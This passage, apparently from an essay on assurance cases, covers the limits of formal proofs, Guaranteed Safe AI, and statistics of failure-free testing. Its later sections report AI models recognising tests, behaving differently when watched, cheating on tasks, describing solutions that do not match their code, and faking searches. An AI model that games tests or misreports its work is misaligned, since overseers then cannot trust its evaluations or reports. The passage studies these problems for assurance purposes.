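A decompression library could therefore satisfy its proof and still return the wrong file. The proof is still valuable because it rules out memory errors for every input under 64 MB, which fuzzing could never do, and attackers commonly use such errors to take over computers. But someone who reads only that the library is "formally verified" may expect the proof to cover much more. Keles complains that people use the phrase for many different things.

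### The specification may omit what people need

Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, insisted that the most anyone can prove is that a program satisfies a formal specification. In a passage that Bloomfield and Rushby quote, he wrote that mathematical argument cannot establish whether the specification "actually does something useful".

The pump has this problem. Its specification limits the dose for each request. If a nurse enters the prescribed dose, sees no confirmation and enters it again, the pump accepts both requests and the patient receives twice the prescribed dose. The proof is still correct, because neither request was above the limit. A better specification would limit the total over an hour. The developers also need to specify when the pump *must* deliver insulin, because a pump that never delivered any would satisfy the hourly limit.

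People who understand how a system is used can find omissions like these by examining its specification. Writing a proof can help, since an engineer who has to write down every condition may notice a missing one. A proof can also show that two requirements contradict each other, but it cannot by itself reveal a need that nobody has written down.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives some idea of how much a written rule matters. The researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was meant to follow. In one method, the model wrote informal correctness proofs, which no proof checker examined. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rules, but only 8 when the model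 had to infer them from the code. Ordinary code review by the model found 20 with the rules and 11 without. The sample is small and covers only four projects, and the model may have seen some of the bugs in training, but the gap is large for both methods.

Mathematics has an advantage because a proved statement can sometimes be checked against a standard one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem, and how a separate program confirmed that the statement it had proved matched the one in Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics. A new medical device has no standard statement of what it should do. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that Claude could write most of the proofs by itself. Most of the human work went into making sure that the formal statements had their intended meaning,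 even though requirements in cryptography are comparatively exact.

### The model may not match the world

The pump's proof treats r and p as ordinary whole numbers, but suppose the pump's chip stores numbers in 16 bits. The largest number it can hold is 65,535, after which it starts again from zero. If a nurse requests 6,554 hundredths of a unit, the chip calculates 10r as 4 instead of 65,540. Since 4 is not greater than 11p for any prescribed dose, the pump accepts the request and delivers about 65.5 units.

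In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proving how a physical system will behave is impossible in principle, however good the techniques become. He distinguished a program as an abstract object from a program that makes a physical machine do something. People can prove theorems about the abstract object, he said, but they can only learn by experience what the machine will do.

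Ten computer scientists sent a furious letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, objecting that he had attacked a view nobody held. Verification researchers knew that their proofs were about models, just as structural engineers know that their calculations are about idealised bridges. John Dobson and Brian Randell took a middle position in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They thought that specialists understood the limits of verification, but that the field's public image promised more.

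Fetzer's distinction is right, and it means that a proof gives confidence in a physical system only to the extent that other evidence supports the model. Proofs are still useful, and engineers can make the model more accurate. If the pump's developers include 16-bit arithmetic in the model, the proof fails at the step that divides by ten, and they find the fault before anyone gets hurt.

One way to improve the model is to verify the compiled program rather than the source code, as Anthropic and Theorem did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used. This kind of proof doesn't assume that the compiler is free of bugs, but it still assumes that the models of the processor and the operating system are accurate.

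A fault can also lie in supporting software that the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, and finding a memory error. The error was in the Lean runtime, which the verified program needs to run, so the theorem about the compression code remained true.

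Companies that sell verified software do not always make these boundaries obvious. In February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a firm known for verified code (*Cryspen Series*, 2026). Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that the firm had always explained its assumptions to customers, but Cryspen also began revising its documentation to make the guarantees clearer.

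Users are part of the environment too. A model can allow for everything they might do, so it does not need to predict what they will do. The pump's rule works for any number a nurse enters, so its proof does not depend on how nurses make mistakes. But this approach covers only the actions the designers thought to include. For example, r and p cannot represent a nurse fitting the wrong cartridge.

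### Properties without an agreed definition

Doctors can agree on how much insulin is an overdose, but harmful chatbot advice is much harder to define mathematically because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on facts about the patient. For example, telling someone to stop taking a blood thinner might be sensible before an operation and fatal at another time.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general form of this example. A specification that bans harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world to predict the advice's effects. Developers could instead require a chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. A specification for honesty has the same problem, since a lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes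 to be false. "Harm" is also vague, so people will disagree about borderline cases even if they know all the facts.

Formal definitions of harm exist, and Joseph Halpern, a co-author of the paper, helped develop one. But people also have to agree that a definition captures what they mean by harm, and they have not agreed on one for general-purpose assistants. They may agree on one for particular uses. For example, a system that designs drugs could have a limit on how toxic its molecules may be.

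A precise substitute for a vague property is often called a proxy. For example, a developer could try to prove that a chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose in the official drug guide. The developer would then have to argue that this proxy covers enough of what people mean by harm, which brings back the problem of an incomplete specification.

### The debate over Guaranteed Safe AI

Despite these difficulties, Dalrymple and colleagues want mathematical guarantees to become the basis of safety for powerful AI systems. Their approach, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

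- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, with allowance for uncertainty.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

A verifier can check an AI system's outputs without anyone having to understand how the system produced them. For example, if an AI proposes settings for a chemical plant, a verifier could check each proposal against a model of the plant and block any that might raise the pressure above a safe limit.

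The main argument for this approach is that testing can miss failures, especially when somebody is trying to cause one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections, and an AI system might search for flaws in the calculations, which a bridge cannot do.

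Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the obvious objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the specification should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which somebody has to estimate from evidence about the world.

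They also argue that an AI system that can carry out a complicated and catastrophic plan must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every dangerous action the system might take.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and Bloomfield and Rushby give much the same reason for writing down sideclaims.

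Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats people most fear from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, someone would need an accurate model of what it does in a human body and far more detailed measurements of the body's initial state than anyone can obtain. He did not expect advances in AI to remove these problems.

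Nora Ammann, another co-author of the original paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees are relative to a world model and were never meant to be absolute. The 2024 paper does define a guarantee this way. Her reply answers the charge that the approach promises certainty, but not Dickson's doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of biology or society.

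The approach therefore looks most promising where people control the environment and can define failure. Examples include the plant controller and much of the software around an AI model, such as the code that keeps it from reaching the internet. The Guaranteed Safe AI newsletter moved in this direction in late 2025, turning towards security under the title *Can we secure AI with formal methods*.

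### Which obstacles do cheap proofs remove?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Language models often make things up, but he pointed out that this hardly matters for proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Events have largely supported his prediction. Inc. Russia reports that researchers used AI to verify the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500. A comparable project had taken three specialists five months.

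Cheap proofs thus remove much of the labour cost of verifying conventional software. Rice's theorem still applies to any algorithm, including an AI model, but undecidability seldom stopped engineers from verifying programs they had designed themselves. State explosion and the NP-completeness of network verification also remain, because they concern the difficulty of the problem rather than the price of an expert's time. AI may find clever proofs for particular networks, but the worst cases will remain hard to verify.

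AI can draft a specification quickly and find contradictions in it, but if the same model misunderstands what people want, it may write a wrong specification, a program that satisfies it and a valid proof that the program does so. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4, warn in the Inc. Russia report that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with those choices, but people with other interests agree. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes &Truth, a startup that Clark Barrett of the 2017 network study co-founded to automate verification, and notes that someone still has to define how an application should behave.

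Cheaper proofs also make more accurate models affordable. A company that could once pay only for a proof about its source code may now be able to verify the compiled program as well. But it still needs measurements to show that a motor or sensor behaves as modeled, and cheaper proofs don't help define "harmful".

### How a proof fits into an assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby treat a proof as evidence. The proof itself stays outside the case, and the case contains a claim such as "this program satisfies this specification", with the proof as its support. Other claims explain why the method and the tools deserve trust. The part of the pump's case about excessive requests might look like this:

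- Claim: The pump rejects any request for more than 10% above the prescribed dose.
    - Argument step (substitution): Infer what the pump does from what its program does in the model.
    - Sideclaim: The formal specification expresses this limit, the pumps on sale contain the verified program, and their chips behave as the model assumes.
    - Claim: The program satisfies the formal specification.
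        - Argument step (evidence incorporation): Read the result from the proof checker's record.
        - Sideclaim: The checker is reliable, and the record refers to this program and this specification.
        - Evidence: A machine-checked proof.

The proof is stronger evidence for the lower claim than any number of tests, because it covers every pair of doses. An assessor who accepts it can spend less time on the program's logic and more on the sideclaims, which still need other kinds of evidence. Clinicians can review the specification, and engineers can compare the software on a finished pump with the verified version.

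Testing is still useful after a proof. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his business had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further defects. Wilson sells testing, but the pump shows how testing can find what a proof missed. If the proof assumed ordinary whole numbers, a technician who requested 6,554 hundredths of a unit on a real pump would discover in seconds that the chip does not handle numbers that way.

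## What a piece of evidence is worth

The request for 6,554 hundredths of a unit is a good test of the insulin pump, because a pump with the 16-bit fault will deliver the dose and a sound pump will reject it. A request for the prescribed 500 hundredths would be a poor test for this fault. Both pumps would deliver the right amount, so a pass would give no reason to think the pump was sound. To judge a piece of evidence, an assessor has to ask how likely it would be if the claim were false, as well as if it were true.

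### Good's measure

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, put this comparison into a formula. For a claim C and evidence E:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In base 10, a weight of 1 means the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A weight of 0 means the evidence is equally likely either way, and evidence with a negative weight counts against the claim.

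Suppose a sound pump rejects the large request 99% of the time and a faulty one 1% of the time. A rejection then has a weight of log 99, or about 2. If both pumps handle the ordinary request correctly 99% of the time, a pass has a weight of log 1, which is 0, so a thousand passes add up to 0. Good used logarithms so that he could add the weights of independent pieces of evidence.

Weight is different from confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use the example of a test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result is ten times as likely in someone who is ill, so its weight is 1. But if only 1% of people have the disease, then among 1,000 people the test picks out all ten who are ill and 99 who are healthy. Someone with a positive result has about a 9% chance of being ill,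 although people asked to estimate this give answers that average 85%. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Unlike weight, which depends only on the evidence, confidence also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby use weight to decide whether evidence is good enough to support a claim, and only then calculate how probable the claim is. They don't insist on exact numbers. They prefer Good's measure for testing how well evidence discriminates, because assessors have to imagine that the claim is false to use it.

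That exercise can show that evidence which seems to support a claim actually counts against it. In a puzzle of Good's, one world has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. A second world has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody in one of these worlds picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is evidence against the claim that all ravens in that world are black, with a weight of about −1, because black ravens are about ten times as common in the second world, where the claim is false. In software, a report that testers found and fixed 200 bugs may reflect thorough work, but testers are also more likely to find that many bugs in a badly written program.

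Evidence can also support a different claim from the one it seems to support. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes to decide where to add armour. It found 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that all these planes had survived, so the holes in the fuselage were evidence that planes could survive hits there. He recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engines.

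### A model of software testing

Nobody knows exactly how often an incorrect program would pass its tests. Bloomfield and Rushby show how to reason about this with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities, and software calculates what they imply.

The four main variables in their example are the specification, the system, the test result and the test oracle. A test oracle is whatever testers use to judge whether the system's output is right, such as a list of expected doses. Engineers derive both the system and the oracle from the specification. The model starts with a 99% probability that the specification is correct. The system has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 50% chance if it isn't.

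According to the model, a correct system passes its tests with a probability of 98.53% and an incorrect one with a probability of 33.07%. For 10,000 systems, that gives roughly the following numbers:

| | Correct systems | Incorrect systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 9,851 | 149 |
| Pass the tests | 9,706 | 49 |
| Fail the tests | 145 | 100 |

An assessor can be about 99.5% confident that a system that passes the test is correct. The assessor would already have most of that confidence before the test, because 98.5% of the systems in this model are correct. A pass is only three times as likely for a correct system as for an incorrect one, which gives it a weight of 0.47. A failure has a weight of about −1.7, but 59% of the systems that fail are still correct because correct systems are so common.

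So many incorrect systems pass because the system and the oracle can share a mistake. Of the 149 incorrect systems, 50 come from an incorrect specification, in which case the oracle is almost certainly wrong too. If the specification for the pump gives the wrong limit for children, the list of expected doses will probably contain the same limit, and the tests will not detect the error. More tests with the same oracle would not help much.

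Bloomfield and Rushby instead add a check on the specification before testing begins. Assessors judge whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it would probably reveal whether it expresses what people need. If they require high confidence that it is, the probability that an incorrect system passes the tests falls from 33.07% to 13.33%, while a correct system passes 99.45% of the time. A correct system is then about 7.5 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, and the weight of a pass as evidence rises to 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may explain why several objectives in the aviation guidelines DO-178C concern the quality of requirements.

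The inputs are invented, or "plucked from the air", as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, and one seems to be a misprint. The printed table gives an incorrect system a 30% chance of passing if the oracle is bad, but the results follow only if that chance is about 86%. The model is useful for showing how the quantities affect one another, but engineers would need their own estimates for a real system.

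### How many tests without a failure?

For a simple device, the probability that a bad one passes can be calculated. Suppose the pump's cut-off fails on a proportion p of the occasions when the pump needs it, and that each test is independent of the others. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want a device this bad to have at most a 5% chance of passing need:

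(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the minimum n is about 3/p. Engineers need 299 tests without a failure to rule out a failure probability of one in 100, and 2,995 to rule out one in 1,000.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a device with a failure probability of p or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that an assessor should be 95% sure, because that also depends on what other failure probabilities the device might have had. A cut-off that fails once in 10,000 times has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests, so a clean record is strong evidence for it over one that fails once in 1,000. A cut-off that fails once in 1,100 times also meets the target but has only a 7% chance of passing, so a clean record barely distinguishes it from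 one that just misses the target.

The rule also assumes that no test fails. If one does, engineers need about 4.7/p tests in total to reach the same confidence. If they repair the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

### Failure rates too low to test

The same rule works for systems that run continuously, with hours instead of tests. To support the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The 115,000 years mentioned earlier is one billion hours, and running that long without a failure would give only 63% confidence. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take over 340 years to reach three billion hours.

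Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the rule to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars were at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs data on nearly 100 deaths. A large fleet can cover such distances, but only once the cars are in public use, and their software will change along the way.

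In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether there was a way around this problem for software that people's lives depend on. They first considered reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which faults turn up during debugging. These models do not help, because once failures are rare enough for such software, waiting for the next one takes as long as the test the model was supposed to replace.

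They then considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can keep working when another fails. Suppose two versions each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, which is better than the target. But if 1% of the first version's failures happen when the second also fails, they will fail together about once in ten million hours, which is 100 times more often than the target allows.

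The two versions meet the target only if no more than one in 10,000 of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second. By the 3/p rule, engineers would have to observe 30,000 failures of the first version without a coincidence. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes three billion hours, as long as before. Engineers also can't assume that the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

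Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor begins with no preference among the possible failure rates and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After a year without failure, the system therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without one, and about a one in 9,000 chance of failing in the next hour.

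Someone who believes after a year of testing that the chance of failure is one in a billion must have believed nearly the same before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, including good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts fail. They thought combining different kinds of evidence would help, but not nearly enough. The software may still be reliable, and some programs may never fail, but their argument implies that engineers could not show this with the methods they had.

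### What belief in perfection can add

Later work examined what an assessor can conclude from a modest prior belief. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can honestly give them all. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), needs only one or two beliefs. It gives the most pessimistic result that any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would produce.

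One useful belief is the "probability of perfection", the probability that a system contains no fault that would ever make it fail in use. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out what can follow from it in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). Call this probability θ, and suppose that the system has then passed n independent tests without a failure. However pessimistic the assessor is about the case where the system has a fault, the following bound holds, where e is about 2.718:

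P(failure on the next demand) ≤ [(1 − θ) / θ] × 1 / (e × n)

The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in n demands. A more frequent fault would probably have shown up in the tests, and a rarer one would cause fewer failures. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about one in 24,000 if θ is 90% and about one in 2,700 if θ is 50%.

If θ is 99%, about 3.7 million hours without a failure are enough to bring the probability of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion. 1,000 copies running at once would accumulate those hours in about five months. The bound is an average over the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate, so it is weaker than 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion. It may still be what an assessor needs for a decision about the next hour.

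Belief that a system is perfect also improves on the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini calculated. If θ is 90% and a system has run for a year without a failure, the probability that it will run for another year without one is at least 97% in the worst case. If the second year also passes without a failure, the two-year record supports a prediction about the next two years. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise suggest combining confidence in a case with a record of failure-free testing or early use to get worst-case estimates of long-term reliability.

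However, somebody has to justify the 99%. Tests alone can't, because a system with a very rare fault would pass them too. The confidence has to come from the design, analysis and proofs, and it must allow for mistakes in the specification and the model. An assessor with only 50% confidence in perfection would need about 370 million hours instead of 3.7 million. The method suits a small shutdown system whose designers kept it simple enough to understand, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can always find reasons to believe an existing machine-learning system is safe, because it lacks the kind of design that could provide them.

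### Do the tests resemble use?

All of these calculations assume that the tests present the same situations as real use, in about the same proportions. Suppose 1% of the pump's patients are infants, the tests include only adult doses, and the pump gives one infant in ten an overdose. The real failure probability is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, and a million adult tests would not reveal it.

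Chatbots have far more varied uses than pumps, and developers often choose test questions for their difficulty. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more representative method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the new model misbehaved and used this to predict its behavior after release.

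Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with what users experienced for several models in the GPT-5 series, but they fixed the predictions before looking at the results only for GPT-5.4. Across all the models, when the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method's prediction for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mostly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

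Even a perfectly realistic simulation is subject to the 3/p rule. A million conversations without a given failure rule out only rates above about three in a million. Williams and colleagues give an example in which a simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest sampling dangerous situations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but new capabilities may create dangers that no old conversation would reveal.

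### AI models that recognise tests

Unlike a pump, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, the test results are not reliable evidence of how safely it will behave in use.

Models can distinguish conventional tests from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use and 5.12% of the simulated conversations. It seems to have recognised the conventional tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

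Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a model's own aims, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use. Such remarks can become more common without anyone intending it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that the rate of such remarks in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of the training of an earlier model, o3, even though that part was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tasks.

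The absence of remarks about grading or oversight is not very reassuring either. In one test that puts the model under pressure to falsify a log, the share of responses with such remarks fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training and o3's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to keep its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning. The researchers could not yet tell which.

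It is harder to establish whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to behave unusually well after recognising a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. But it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

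The same month, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that training had reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that the model's growing awareness of being tested might have distorted the result. Anthropic was more optimistic about Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. It reported that the model's internal states largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects".

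Knowing they are being evaluated does not always make models behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

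The explanation seems to be that models often misjudged the test's purpose. Those that correctly guessed that it concerned warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it concerned resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its results substantially. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, but the experiment gives some reason to think that beliefs about a test's purpose affect behaviour.

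Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated less when told that its task was part of a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task in which cheating was tempting. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The sentence hints at what the test measures, which may be why it worked on Fable 5.2, while simply announcing a test had no clear effect on OpenAI's models. peralice calls the findings tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

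Fable 5.2 also made cheating harder to detect. Its descriptions of its solutions did not match its code, and peralice at first thought the automated graders had wrongly flagged it. This is another example of the bad oracle problem, but here the system under test helped mislead the people checking the result.

### How recognition weakens a pass

peralice's figures can show what this does to the weight of a pass. Suppose an assessor wants to distinguish an honest model, which never cheats, from one that cheats on 34% of real tasks. If the second model behaves the same way in tests, it has a probability of 0.66^10, or about 1.6%, of passing ten independent tests. Ten passes are then about 64 times as likely from the honest model, a weight of 1.8. If it recognises the tests and cheats on only 7% of them, it passes all ten with a probability of 0.93^10, or about 48%. The passes are now only twice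 as likely from the honest model, a weight of 0.3, and the assessor would need about 57 passes to get back to 64 to one.

More tests help in that example because each one gives the model another chance to slip. They help much less if the model might recognise the whole set of tests at once, for instance by their format, and behave perfectly throughout. Let r be the probability of this, and p the rate at which the model otherwise cheats:

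P(passes all n tests | dishonest model) = r + (1 − r)(1 − p)^n

This probability never falls below r, however large n becomes, so the passes are at most 1/r times as likely from an honest model as from a dishonest one. The table shows the likelihood ratio under three assumptions about the dishonest model.

| Tests passed | Cheats on 34%, as in real use | Cheats on only 7% of tests | Has a 10% chance of recognising the whole set, otherwise cheats on 34% |
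|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 2 | 9 |
| 50 | About 1 billion | 38 | 10 |
| 100 | About 10^18 | About 1,400 | 10 |

The figures in the second column are unrealistic for an actual model, because no assessor can be that sure that the tests are independent and that the model doesn't know it is being tested. Even a 10% chance of complete recognition limits the weight to 1. To exceed that limit, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence or a reason to think that r is smaller.

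A model can also do worse in tests than in real use. If a model that respects warnings in real use often fails the warnings test because it misunderstands the test's purpose, a failure is weaker evidence that the model is unsafe. Such tests can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

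Assessors therefore need to know both how often a model recognises tests and what it does as a result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. An investigation of Mythos 5.2's internal states connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of the size or direction of the effect. The direction matters because the right correction depends on whether recognising a test makes a model more or less careful.

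Developers can make tests more realistic, as Williams and colleagues did. For programming tasks, this requires another AI model to imitate the responses of files and websites, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. Newer models may also recognise tests that fooled older ones. Developers can also suppress a model's internal signs that it knows it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether it still passes. If suppression works, a dishonest model is less likely to pass, so a pass is stronger evidence. But suppressing only the signs that researchers know about may leave others intact. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers currently believe.

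## How confidence in the whole case is calculated

An assessor may be 95% confident that the insulin pump's cut-off works and 80% confident that its hazard list is complete. The decision depends on the top claim, so the assessor must combine these judgements. Many do this informally, in words, but people understand words such as "likely" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

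In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a method for calculating confidence. The assessor starts with the evidence at the bottom of the case and works upwards. At each argument step, a formula calculates confidence in the claim above from confidence in the subclaims and the sideclaim.

### A step with one subclaim

Take the earlier step from a subclaim about test coverage to the claim that the pump's software contains no unreachable code. Here the sideclaim is that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program. The assessor is 80% confident in the subclaim and 90% confident in the sideclaim, and gives the inference from coverage to reachable code 95%. The method multiplies the three:

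0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684

The assessor should therefore be about 68% confident that there is no unreachable code, although none of the three figures was below 80%.

The multiplication assumes that learning whether the sideclaim is true would not change the assessor's confidence in the subclaim. For any two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and P(B | A) equals P(B) only if the claims are independent.

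### Why several subclaims need different rules

When a step has several subclaims, the right formula for confidence depends on why the author included them. Suppose the assessor is certain of the sideclaim and 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three subclaims. Doubt is one minus confidence, so the doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rules give very different results for these figures.

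| Rule | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | The claim above needs all three subclaims, which may be related in any way. |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The claim above needs all three, and they are independent. |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The claim above needs all three, and the last two figures assume that the earlier subclaims are true. |
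| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each subclaim covers a separate and equal share of the possibilities. |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | Each subclaim covers a separate share, and the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. |
| Maximum | The largest of the three | 0.90 | Each subclaim supports the whole claim, but the weaker two add nothing to the strongest. |
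| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 | Each subclaim supports the whole claim, and the doubts are independent. |

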